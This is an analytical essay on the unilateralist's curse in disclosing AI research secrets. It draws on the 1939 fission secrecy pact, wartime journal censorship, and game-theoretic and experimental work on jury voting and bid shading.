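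Other institutions let individuals be too optimistic and then catch their mistakes. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because the many later stages of testing exist partly to find such dangers. Entrepreneurs also pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and most people are usually right. Because of the curse, each entrepreneur should expect to probably fail, but society benefits from their trying. When a company fails, the people who lose money are mostly those who chose to take the risk.

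Armstrong expects the curse to do the most damage in under-regulated areas, new technologies, and tail risks, which are small chances of extreme harm. When researchers made flu viruses more dangerous to study them, they defended the work with the usual tools of scientific safety, such as internal reviews and reviews by scientists with similar priorities. Those tools were not designed for a small chance of catastrophe. There is also little data about such risks, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions.

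That kind of disagreement weakens the protection people get when a harm is obvious. If a disclosure would do ten times as much harm and everyone's errors are also ten times as large, the chance that at least one of five people makes it doesn't change. If the harm stays at −1 and only the errors double, that chance rises from 58% to 84%.

Armstrong's example of an under-regulated product is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect or control pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have taken more care, knowing that nobody else would catch a mistake. With new technologies, much depends on whether regulators can undo the damage. A large technology company can give a harmful but popular product to so many people at once that governments may be unable to withdraw it, while a small company's product is easier to stop.

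In 2016 Armstrong wrote that future AI, though not the AI of that time, belonged to all three areas. Disclosure is a particularly hard case. When a drug moves to the next stage of testing, the people who test it are responsible for finding out whether it is dangerous, whereas rival developers who find the training method on the internet will mostly want to know whether it works.

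## When one disclosure undoes the restraint of others

If twenty people know the researcher's training method and each has a 16% chance of wrongly releasing it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. This calculation assumes that one release does all the harm, which is reasonable for a secret, since one person can reveal it, but not for an opinion that thousands of people already repeat.

One person's disclosure undoes everyone else's restraint only under four conditions:

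1. The others' silence really does keep the information from the people who would use it.
2. One disclosure is enough for those people to act.
3. Nobody can take the disclosure back.
4. Nobody else was about to disclose the information or discover it independently.

The training method could meet all four conditions. Rivals don't have it, a copy of the code would let them use it, nothing could make them forget it, and the other people who know it have no plans to publish. The two-year date fails the first condition because Hassabis has told a newspaper much the same thing. A rumour that the company has made an old method work would meet the second condition only for rivals who could work out the details themselves.

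### Secrets and salience

A timeline claim influences people mainly by making AGI more salient, and salience usually builds up over many statements. How much each statement adds depends on how many people hear it and how much they trust the speaker. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one month 100 students each post a short timeline for 1,000 readers, and the head of a leading laboratory gives an interview that reaches 4.9 million people. Of the 5 million total exposures, each student accounts for 0.02% and all 100 together for 2%. If one student keeps quiet, no investor or minister will notice, but if the head of the laboratory keeps quiet, 98% of the exposures disappear. The speaker's rank matters much less with a secret, because a student who posts working code reveals it as fully as the head of the laboratory would.

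The unilateralist's curse arises when one disclosure does all the harm, because the most optimistic of the twenty people then decides for everyone. If the harm instead grows in proportion to the number of people who speak, twenty people who each have a 16% chance of speaking will make about three disclosures on average, and do 16% of the harm they would do if they all spoke. One person alone would also do 16% of their possible harm on average, so the group's size doesn't make it more reckless, and each member who stays silent still reduces the harm.

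Salience also fades as newspapers move on to other subjects, while posted code keeps working.

Disclosing an opinion can sometimes have the same effect as disclosing a secret. The first senior employee to admit that a company privately expects AGI in two years reveals something that later employees only confirm. But most people with a view about timelines are in the position of the students, and the unilateralist's curse is a poor guide to what their silence achieves. The curse applies much better to a result that a small group is withholding.

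### Restraint as delay

Few secrets last for ever, so it helps to measure restraint by how long it delays disclosure. Suppose each of the twenty people has a 2% chance of disclosing the method in any month, independently of the others. The probability that all twenty stay silent for a month is 0.98²⁰, or 0.668. The chance of a disclosure is therefore 33% a month, and the average wait for the first one is 1/0.332, or about 3.0 months.

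| People who might still disclose | Average wait for the first disclosure |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 months |
| 19 | 3.1 months |
| 10 | 5.5 months |
| 5 | 10.4 months |
| 2 | 25.3 months |
| 1 | 50 months |
| 0 | No disclosure |

If one of the twenty resolves never to disclose, the average wait before disclosure grows by about four days. If a sole holder made the same resolution, the secret would be kept permanently instead of for an average of 50 months. Most of the benefit comes from persuading the last few people. Twenty gains of four days would add up to about eleven weeks, but if all twenty resolve to stay silent, the secret never leaves the group.

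Disclosure can still do harm. A person who posts the method today ends secrecy that would otherwise have lasted three more months on average, whereas promising silence could have added only four days. Three months may be long enough for safety researchers to test the method, or too short to matter.

Even if everyone who knows the method stays silent, outsiders may find it themselves. If a rival has a 5% chance each month of finding it independently, total silence keeps it from the rival for 20 months on average. The calculation also leaves out people's influence on one another. Someone whose promise persuades nine colleagues to make the same promise raises the average wait from 3.0 months to 5.5, so one person's restraint is most useful as a way to get others to join. Leo Szilard, a physicist without a job, tried to organize this kind of joint restraint in 1939.

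### The fission pact of 1939

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split also releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power or destroy a city. At the start of 1939, nobody knew whether fission released these extra neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct how a few physicists tried to keep the answer from Germany.

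Their leader was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis and had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He had assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought his chain reaction unworkable and partly because they suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

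Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission, and the leading nuclear physicist there was Enrico Fermi of Columbia University. Fermi responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" As Szilard later recalled, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant preparing for the worst.

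Szilard expected that Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris, would also look for the neutrons released in fission. In a letter of 2 February 1939, he warned Joliot of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he made no definite request. He wrote that American physicists were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he assumed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group now knew that it had a formidable competitor and had little reason to think that the competitor would wait. No cable came, and the French decided to publish.

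By the middle of March, Szilard and Fermi had each found the neutrons in separate experiments at Columbia. On 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. A few days later Szilard, Fermi and the physicist Edward Teller met in Washington to decide whether to let the journal print them. Szilard and Teller were against it. Fermi considered publication basic to the morality of science, but he said that this was a democracy and that he would accept the majority's wish, and he agreed to ask the journal to hold the papers indefinitely.

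Almost at once, they learned that *Nature* had published the French result on 18 March. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the average number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because they would see his results and he wouldn't see theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

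The French paper came close to meeting the four conditions. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing experiments of this kind, so two groups could have kept the result from everyone else for a time. One paper was enough to reveal it, and nobody could withdraw it. The fourth condition is more doubtful, because without Szilard the Columbia group would have published within weeks. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and J. Robert Oppenheimer thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew of fission. The experiment was also inexpensive. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and saw the neutrons in an afternoon using equipment a colleague had already built. Physicists in Germany or the Soviet Union might well have done the same within a year.

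Joliot hadn't broken an agreement, since there wasn't one yet. The physicists in America had known of his interest for weeks before they settled on a proposal, and by then his paper was in print.

### How the pact failed

Szilard and his friends now organized the agreement they had only hinted at in February. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Hans Halban, a friend who worked with Joliot, to propose that physicists keep submitting papers but ask journals to delay printing them. The date of receipt would protect each author's claim to a discovery, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, promised their support. So did the editor of the *Physical Review* and a group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium. The Danish physicist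 Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but agreed to join.

Joliot's group refused. In their first cable, they called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already learned of the Washington group's work from a press release of 24 February. Szilard answered that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, and asked again. Joliot cabled that he thought they should publish now.

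Weart lists several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees only loosely attached to Columbia's physics department. They might have trusted it more if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. They needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power, and they expected copies of secret manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. They also thought a bomb unlikely for many years. That was reasonable while physicists imagined a bomb made of many tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare isotope that would make a small one possible.

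Only some of these reasons fit the unilateralist's curse. Joliot's doubts about the bomb fit because they were an honest error about the consequences of publishing, and the most optimistic laboratory decided for all the others. But the wish for priority and money was a private interest that a better estimate of the danger might not have removed. In a letter of 19 April, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but wrote that it could work only if it covered every laboratory capable of doing the research. The delay calculation supports the same point, but Joliot used it as a reason to publish rather than to recruit the remaining laboratories.

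Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly, it seems, because of a misunderstanding. According to Szilard, Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was already out. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep the results secret. When members of a secrecy pact don't know who else belongs to it, they can easily mistake a fellow member's knowledge for evidence of a leak.

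The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April. A week later, *Nature* printed Joliot's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible.

### What prompted the Germans

On 24 April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office that nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than ordinary ones, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. Weart ties their letter to Joliot's April paper, and so to the disclosure that defeated the pact. The timing makes this link uncertain, because *Nature* published the paper on a Saturday and Harteck and Groth dated their letter the following Monday. A copy may have reached Hamburg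 over the weekend, but the French paper of 18 March had been available for five weeks and already showed that fission released neutrons.

Other Germans had reacted sooner. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, report that after the March paper the head of research at Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, immediately told his staff to collect everything published on fission. They also quote Harteck's explanation after the war that "there was no support for scientific research in those days". Harteck, a chemist looking for money, had a reason to write to the army as soon as he had a plausible weapon to offer. So the March paper probably mattered more to Germany than the April one. If so, by the time Joliot refused to hold back in April, restraint could no longer have kept Germany from starting.

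The April paper had a clearer effect in Britain, where it led the physicist George Thomson to warn the government and begin experiments with uranium. Thomson later chaired the MAUD Committee, which concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its report did much to persuade the United States to build one. If Joliot's disclosure hastened any bomb, it was probably the Allies' rather than Germany's.

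### The graphite measurement

Szilard did not give up, and in July he wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper calculating that uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction. He also used it as a bargaining chip by having Albert Einstein tell the White House that the paper would appear unless somebody asked for it to be withheld.

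A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing extremely few of them. Graphite was cheap, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured its absorption and found that it was low enough. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the result to himself.

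In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same quantity and got more than twice Fermi's value, probably because his graphite contained impurities. German physicists gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was rare and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Americans corrected French and British physicists who had also misjudged graphite, but nobody corrected the Germans.

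By the four conditions, this looks like the great success of Szilard's campaign. Germany lacked the figure and would have used it, and a handful of people at Columbia could keep it secret. But according to Ord, Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in 1940, in the same journal that would have printed Fermi's, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so the disclosure did not undo Fermi's restraint. They would have been more likely to notice a paper by Fermi, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1938, especially one that contradicted their own measurement. Fermi's silence may therefore have mattered even though the information was public, as the idea of an attention hazard would predict.

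The effect of the silence is harder to judge. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had already named very pure carbon as a suitable moderator in December 1939, so German physicists lacked only a trustworthy demonstration. With Fermi's figure they could have avoided depending on Norwegian heavy water. But they also stacked their uranium in layers, which was less efficient than the lattice Szilard had worked out in 1939. Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists deliberately avoided completing a reactor, in case it led politicians to demand a bomb. If they are right, a better moderator would have made little difference.

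### Plutonium and the journals

In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he was about to publish. Turner had worked out that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. This was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner thought the idea too speculative to do harm, but he agreed to delay publication when Szilard asked. Three weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley who hadn't seen the connection with bombs published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium.

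The paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, but its effect abroad was surprisingly small. German physicists thought of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, either by themselves or with help from the Berkeley paper. Soviet physicists made no use of the paper until 1943, when spies told them that plutonium could be used in a bomb and they looked up the details in the *Physical Review*. The leak made the article useful to them, although any library could have supplied it earlier.

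Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, finally closed the gap by persuading the editors of scientific journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, dates his proposal for a censorship committee to April 1940. The editors had agreed by the summer. His committee cleared harmless papers and withheld the rest, promising the authors that it would eventually publish their work with the original date. The promise addressed a complaint that had troubled Szilard, who had suggested paying young physicists for giving up publications they needed for their careers.

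Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing and few people still needed to be convinced of the danger. He also needed fewer people to cooperate, because only a few editors could print the revealing papers that dozens of physicists could write. In the delay calculation, that is a move from the top of the table towards the bottom.

Trying to retract a disclosure can draw attention to it. The first edition of the Smyth Report, which the army released days after the bombing of Nagasaki, included a sentence about reactor poisoning. This happens when fission products absorb neutrons, and it can shut a reactor down. The army removed the sentence from the next edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the omission alerted them to the problem.

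One disclosure can also defeat restraint that a court has ordered. In March 1979 an American judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later a small Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The letter led the government to drop its case, and the magazine published the article. The letter probably didn't give anyone a bomb. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, and any newcomer would first have to learn to build the fission bomb needed to set one off.

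### The warning about a German lead

While Szilard was trying to keep technical results from Germany, he also drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. The letter was much more like a timeline claim than a training method, because it gave the government a reason to hurry but very little that an engineer could use.

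The warning to the US government also had to compete for attention, unlike the neutron papers. Fermi briefed the US Navy in March 1939 without result. Einstein's letter led to a committee and a promise of $6,000 for graphite, but months of inaction followed, and he wrote again in March 1940. The committee's chairman received the MAUD report in 1941 and filed it away, until the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had replied. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises a 2015 study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American project. The government was slow to believe and needed several warnings from increasingly credible people, so the bomb did not depend on any single physicist's decision to speak up or stay quiet.

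The feared German lead did not exist, at least by the time it mattered. Germany had the world's first military office for nuclear energy in September 1939, so the fear had some basis. But the Deutsches Museum describes only modest progress by a few dozen scientists, after which Army Ordnance decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war. Popp and de Klerk put the project's cost at about $2 million, a thousandth of what the Americans spent. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports the historian Mark Walker's explanation that German officials and scientists expected to win the war before anyone could finish a bomb. Walker, unlike Popp and de Klerk, rejects the idea that the scientists conspired to deny Hitler the weapon, but on either account the Americans had almost no competition.

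Secrecy made it hard to discover that the German project had stalled. Once both sides had stopped publishing, American physicists could no longer judge German progress from the journals, and Ord is puzzled that the Allies spied so little on the project before 1944. Mutual silence protects each side's methods, but it also hides a rival's lack of progress. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. Ord still considers the race a reasonable decision given the evidence at the time, because a German monopoly would have been so dangerous.

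Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. His departure did not slow the work, which employed thousands of other scientists. He also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so none of them could be swayed by his reasons in time to matter.

### Nuclear physics in 1939 and AI in 2026

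Szilard's plan relied on a clear line between the people who could share the secret and the people who must not have it. Laboratories in New York, Paris and Copenhagen could exchange manuscripts because their countries were not going to use a bomb against each other. AI companies have no such line, because the laboratories best able to keep a training method secret together would also use it to race each other. Circulating the method among members of a pact would therefore cause much of the harm that the pact was meant to prevent.

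AI research also has no equivalent of the handful of editors who made Breit's committee work. Researchers can post a paper or code online the day they finish it, and many take what they know to a new employer. A company can bind its own staff with confidentiality agreements, but these cover only that company and no longer protect a method once a rival works it out from a product.

Rivals' chances of independent discovery differ too. Any competent laboratory that measured the number of neutrons per fission would eventually get the same answer, at little cost. But there are several ways to improve a model, so a rival may never find a particular training method, or may find another that works as well. Testing either at full scale costs far more than the $2,000 borrowed for the neutron experiment. Withholding a training method can therefore delay rivals for longer, but it is pointless if they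 find an equally good alternative.

Ord warns against using the bomb as a guide to later technologies, since the world of 1939 was on the brink of total war and AI is not only a weapon. Still, he infers from it that even a developer of advanced AI with the security of Los Alamos could expect its key ideas to leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A developer that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would then have almost no lead in which to do the safety work. The useful question for the team with the training method may be how much safety work they can finish before someone discloses it.

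## Reasoning as if one's own choice were decisive

Each member of the team that knows the training method still has to decide whether to disclose it, often without being able to ask the others. They may not know who else has the method, and asking could spread it. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and know one another's conclusions cannot disagree, but this doesn't help members who have no safe way to learn what the others have concluded.

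One remedy that requires no discussion is for the researcher to assume that everyone else will stay silent. The researcher's choice matters only in that case, because it changes nothing if somebody else is going to post the method anyway. The researcher should then ask why the others would stay silent. If the likely reason is that they examined the evidence and thought disclosure would do harm, the researcher should take their opinion into account before acting.

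Bostrom and colleagues adapt this idea from auctions, where rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than they estimate the item is worth, a practice economists call bid shading.

### How high to set the bar

In the basic model of the curse, people disclose whenever they estimate the value of disclosure to be above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high the estimate should be if everyone reasons as if their own choice were decisive. They assumed that the true value, *V*, and each person's error both come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone should disclose at any estimate above zero. With two people the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

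The threshold of 0.54 for two people combines two corrections. Since errors vary as much as true values do, the best guess at *V* from an estimate of 0.54 alone is half that, or 0.27. If the other person uses the same threshold and stays silent, their estimate must have been below 0.54, which lowers the best guess to zero. Disclosing and staying silent are therefore equally good at an estimate of 0.54.

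For four people, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a disclosure worth −1 from 50% to 9%, and the group still makes a disclosure worth +1 about 94% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely, the average value of the group's decisions rises from 0.25 to 0.42, compared with 0.34 for one person acting alone. Adding people made the outcome worse in the basic model, but it improves the outcome here because a larger group is more likely to include someone with exceptionally strong evidence.

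The right threshold also depends on how the others decide. If one of two people naively discloses at any estimate above zero, that person's silence means their estimate was negative, which is worse news than an estimate below 0.54. The other person should then require an estimate of about 0.84. Someone whose only colleague would never disclose should use a threshold of zero, as if they were alone.

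A spoiler can reason the same way. An executive who refuses to sign the five companies' joint warning about AGI changes the outcome only if the other four companies are ready to sign. An executive inclined to refuse should therefore ask what those four might have understood better.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the full calculation, because they would have to estimate how many others could act and how reliable those others are, and the value of a real disclosure is rarely a single number that people can compare. Most people can do a rougher version by asking, "Would I still publish this if I knew that everyone else who could publish it had decided not to?"

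### When everyone reasons this way

The meaning of a colleague's silence depends on how that colleague reasons, and the colleague is trying to interpret everyone else's silence too. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this problem in 1998 for juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. Any juror can force an acquittal, just as any team member can force a disclosure, so the same mathematics applies.

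In one example, 15 people know the method. Disclosure is equally likely to be good or harmful, and a harmful disclosure would be as bad as missing a good one. Each person has private evidence, or a signal, for or against disclosure that is right 75% of the time. If disclosure would be harmful and everyone follows their own signal, the method stays secret only if all 15 signals are against disclosure. The chance of that is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%, so someone discloses the method about 99% of the time.

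Everyone following their own signal is not an equilibrium, because a rational person who expected the others to follow their signals would not do the same. A favourable signal triples the odds that disclosure is good, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. A person's choice is decisive only if none of the other 14 people discloses, which implies that all 14 had unfavourable signals. Even if the person's own signal is favourable, the odds that disclosure is good are then 3 × (1/3)¹⁴, or about one in 1.6 million, so they should keep quiet.

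If everyone always stayed silent, even with a favourable signal, their silence would not be evidence of anything. A person with a favourable signal would then have only that signal to go on, which gives a 75% chance that disclosure is good. The person should disclose unless they need to be more than 75% sure, which is the case when a harmful disclosure would be over three times as bad as a missed good one. Universal silence is stable only in that case.

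The solution is a mixed strategy, in which people sometimes act on a favourable signal and sometimes don't. Let *r* be the probability that someone with a favourable signal discloses, and assume that people with unfavourable signals never do. Each person then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75*r* if disclosure is good and 1 − 0.25*r* if it is harmful. Someone with a favourable signal will be willing to do either only if good and harmful are equally likely in the decisive case, so that

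3 × ((1 − 0.75*r*) / (1 − 0.25*r*))¹⁴ = 1.

This gives an *r* of about 0.15. Most people with favourable signals now also stay silent, so one colleague's silence is only weak evidence of harm. Fourteen silences together are just enough to cancel one favourable signal.

| How the 15 people decide | Harmful disclosure made | Good disclosure missed | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own signal | 99% | almost 0% | 49% |
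| Each person with a favourable signal discloses with probability 15% | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One person decides for all, using only their own signal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Reasoning as if one's own choice were decisive more than halves the rate of harmful disclosures, but 15 rational people who cannot communicate still make more mistakes than one of them would alone. The groups in Bostrom and colleagues' model did better because their evidence varied in strength, so each person could set a threshold and act only on unusually strong evidence. In this example, every favourable signal is equally strong, and people can hold back only by choosing at random whether to act, which wastes information. Real evidence about a training method varies in strength, so the thresholds are probably the better guide.

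The game has other equilibria. In one, a particular person decides and the rest always stay silent (third row of the table). But people who can't communicate have no obvious way to choose that person.

If many more people learned the method and used the mixed strategy, the chance of a harmful disclosure would stay close to 42%, whereas in the basic model it approaches certainty. Better evidence helps much more than a smaller group. With signals that are right 90% of the time, the chance for a very large group is about 24%. Harmful disclosures also become less likely when they would do more damage, but the group then misses many good ones. If a harmful disclosure would be seven-thirds as bad as a missed good one, the 15 people disclose harmful information only 12% of the time, but they fail to disclose good information 67% of the time.

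### Whether people do reason this way

Experiments on juries give some reason for optimism. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory on groups of three and six. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. The experimenters chose a jar at random, and each participant privately drew a ball from it and voted on which jar it was. Under the unanimity rule, the group chose the "guilty" jar only if everyone voted for it, so any one participant could make the group choose the "innocent" jar.

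A participant whose ball pointed to innocence was like the researcher with a favourable signal, and voting "guilty" anyway was like keeping quiet. In theory, these participants should have voted "guilty" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six, but they did so 36% and 48% of the time. They held back more in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. Contrary to the theory, groups also convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which makes sense if members of large groups were too ready to acquit on their own.

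*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports a similar pattern in larger juries, whose members allowed for the case in which their own vote was decisive, but generally less than the theory predicts. Outside a laboratory, people don't know exactly how reliable their evidence is, but that may not be a serious obstacle to voting strategically. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that participants still did so when the experimenters did not tell them how reliable their evidence was.

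People can also hold back without making the inference. Esponda and Vespa (2012) point out in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that some jurors may vote to convict simply because they don't want to make the ultimate decision. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many participants seemed to reason as if their votes were decisive in several versions of the jury game but largely failed to in another, perhaps because the other voters' strategies were counterintuitive.

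Esponda and Vespa designed an experiment to isolate the inference. A jar held ten balls, for example six red and four blue, and a computer program drew one that the participant couldn't see. Two simulated voters knew its colour. Both always voted red if the ball was red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability the participant knew, such as 90%. The participant cast the third vote without seeing the other two, and won $2 if the majority vote matched the ball's colour.

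Most of the balls in the jar are red, but the participant should always vote blue, however many are red. If the ball is red, both simulated voters vote red and the participant's vote makes no difference. The vote matters only when the simulated voters disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. Even after several rounds, 79% of participants who received no feedback failed to follow this strategy, as did 50% of those who received detailed feedback after each round. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), reports an overall failure rate of 50 to 80%.

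When new participants saw the other two votes before casting their own, only 22% failed. Those who succeeded then tried the original version, and 79% of them failed it. Most of them could learn from the other votes only when they had seen them. A researcher who has watched a colleague consider publishing and decide against it should therefore find it easier to learn from that decision than to imagine what 14 silent colleagues think.

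The bids that Holt and Sherman collected in 1994 show the same mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* compares them with the bids of an imaginary buyer who ignores what the seller's acceptance reveals. This buyer would bid 3.56 in a version where the best bid was 3, and 0.81 in another where it was 1. The real buyers' bids were even further off. In a third version, designed so that ignoring the seller's knowledge would do no harm, they bid 2.03 when the best bid was 2. The buyers bid well except when they needed to draw an inference from the decisive case.

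Experience in a related job doesn't seem to prevent this mistake. In an experiment described in the same paper, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts in their work, did no better than students. In laboratory auctions the mistake fades only among extremely experienced bidders, and few people will decide more than once whether to disclose an important AGI secret. Presenting the problem differently may help more. In another experiment, people overbid even when a card with a hidden value replaced the seller, but they mostly stopped when the experimenters restated a simple version of the problem as a choice between lotteries. The researcher could try something similar by writing down what publishing would achieve if someone else also published and what it would achieve if nobody else did.

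Lewis and colleagues test the unilateralist's curse directly in experiments, and Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates one of their games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member first decides how reliable a hint must be to act on it, then gets a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%.

In Baldava's approximation of the results, people in groups of three required a reliability of about 76%, almost exactly the best threshold. In a group of 50, they would require about 77%, although the best threshold is about 97%. If all 50 used 77%, they would open B about 93% of the time when the prize was in A. If they used 97%, they would make that mistake about 4% of the time and still open B 95% of the time when it held the prize. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased the reliability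 people required by only about four points.

These figures are rough because they come from curves that Baldava fitted to the data, but they agree with the jury experiments. People behave almost as they should in small groups but barely adjust as the group grows. Lewis and colleagues ran these games with members of the public and gave AI researchers hypothetical scenarios. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on people with a real and dangerous secret.

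### What the silence of AI insiders is evidence of

The calculations so far assume that people stay silent because they expect disclosure to do harm. Employees of an AI company have many other reasons to stay silent, such as confidentiality agreements, fear of losing their jobs, and shares that would lose value if a rival caught up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing about the company's risks was reassured or bound by a contract.

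The more likely people are to stay silent for such reasons, the less a would-be discloser should adjust for their silence. The table returns to the example of 15 people with 75% accurate signals. It assumes that each of the other 14 would follow their own signal if they felt free to, and shows what someone with a favourable signal should conclude if all 14 stay silent.

| Chance that a colleague would stay silent whatever they believed | Chance that disclosure is good, given 14 silent colleagues |
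|---|---|
| 0% | less than one in a million |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 100% | 75% |

The correction shrinks slowly at first. Even if each colleague had a 50% chance of being unable or unwilling to speak, the silence of all 14 would be strong evidence against disclosure, because about seven of them would have been free to disclose and chose not to. The researcher with the favourable signal should go ahead only if that chance is above about 85%. This requires believing that nearly all the colleagues would have honoured their confidentiality agreements even if they were convinced that breaking them would benefit humanity, which the signatures alone don't establish.

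Their silence is also weaker evidence if they all relied on the same information. If the 14 colleagues formed their views by reading one internal memo, they have only one signal between them. That unfavourable signal would cancel the researcher's own favourable one and leave the odds even.

The same constraints also weaken the curse. If 13 of the 15 would never break their agreements, only two might disclose, and the right threshold in Bostrom and colleagues' model is about 0.54, well below the threshold for 15 people.

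Silence is stronger evidence of concern about harm when people give something up by staying silent. An academic who could become famous by publishing the method, but doesn't, has probably thought hard about the harm. A company's silence about the same method is much weaker evidence, since it would protect a valuable secret whether or not publication was dangerous. But if a company that usually boasts about its results kept quiet about an impressive one that rivals could not copy from the announcement, concern about harm would explain the silence better than commercial interest.

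Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. They presume that most people who could have leaked the papers did not think it would serve the common good. They may be right, but those people's silence is weak evidence for it, because Ellsberg was prosecuted and faced up to 115 years in prison. Some of them may have agreed with him but decided they could not take the risk.

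With an attention hazard, most people are silent because they have never considered whether to speak. Thousands of researchers could have pointed a rival to the unread paper that describes the training method, but nearly all of them either haven't heard of it or don't know that the method works on a large scale. Their silence is therefore not a judgement about the danger, and the researcher should count only the colleagues who know about both the paper and the method's success at scale. Hassabis and others have already spoken publicly about the two-year date, so the researcher's choice about disclosing it cannot be decisive.

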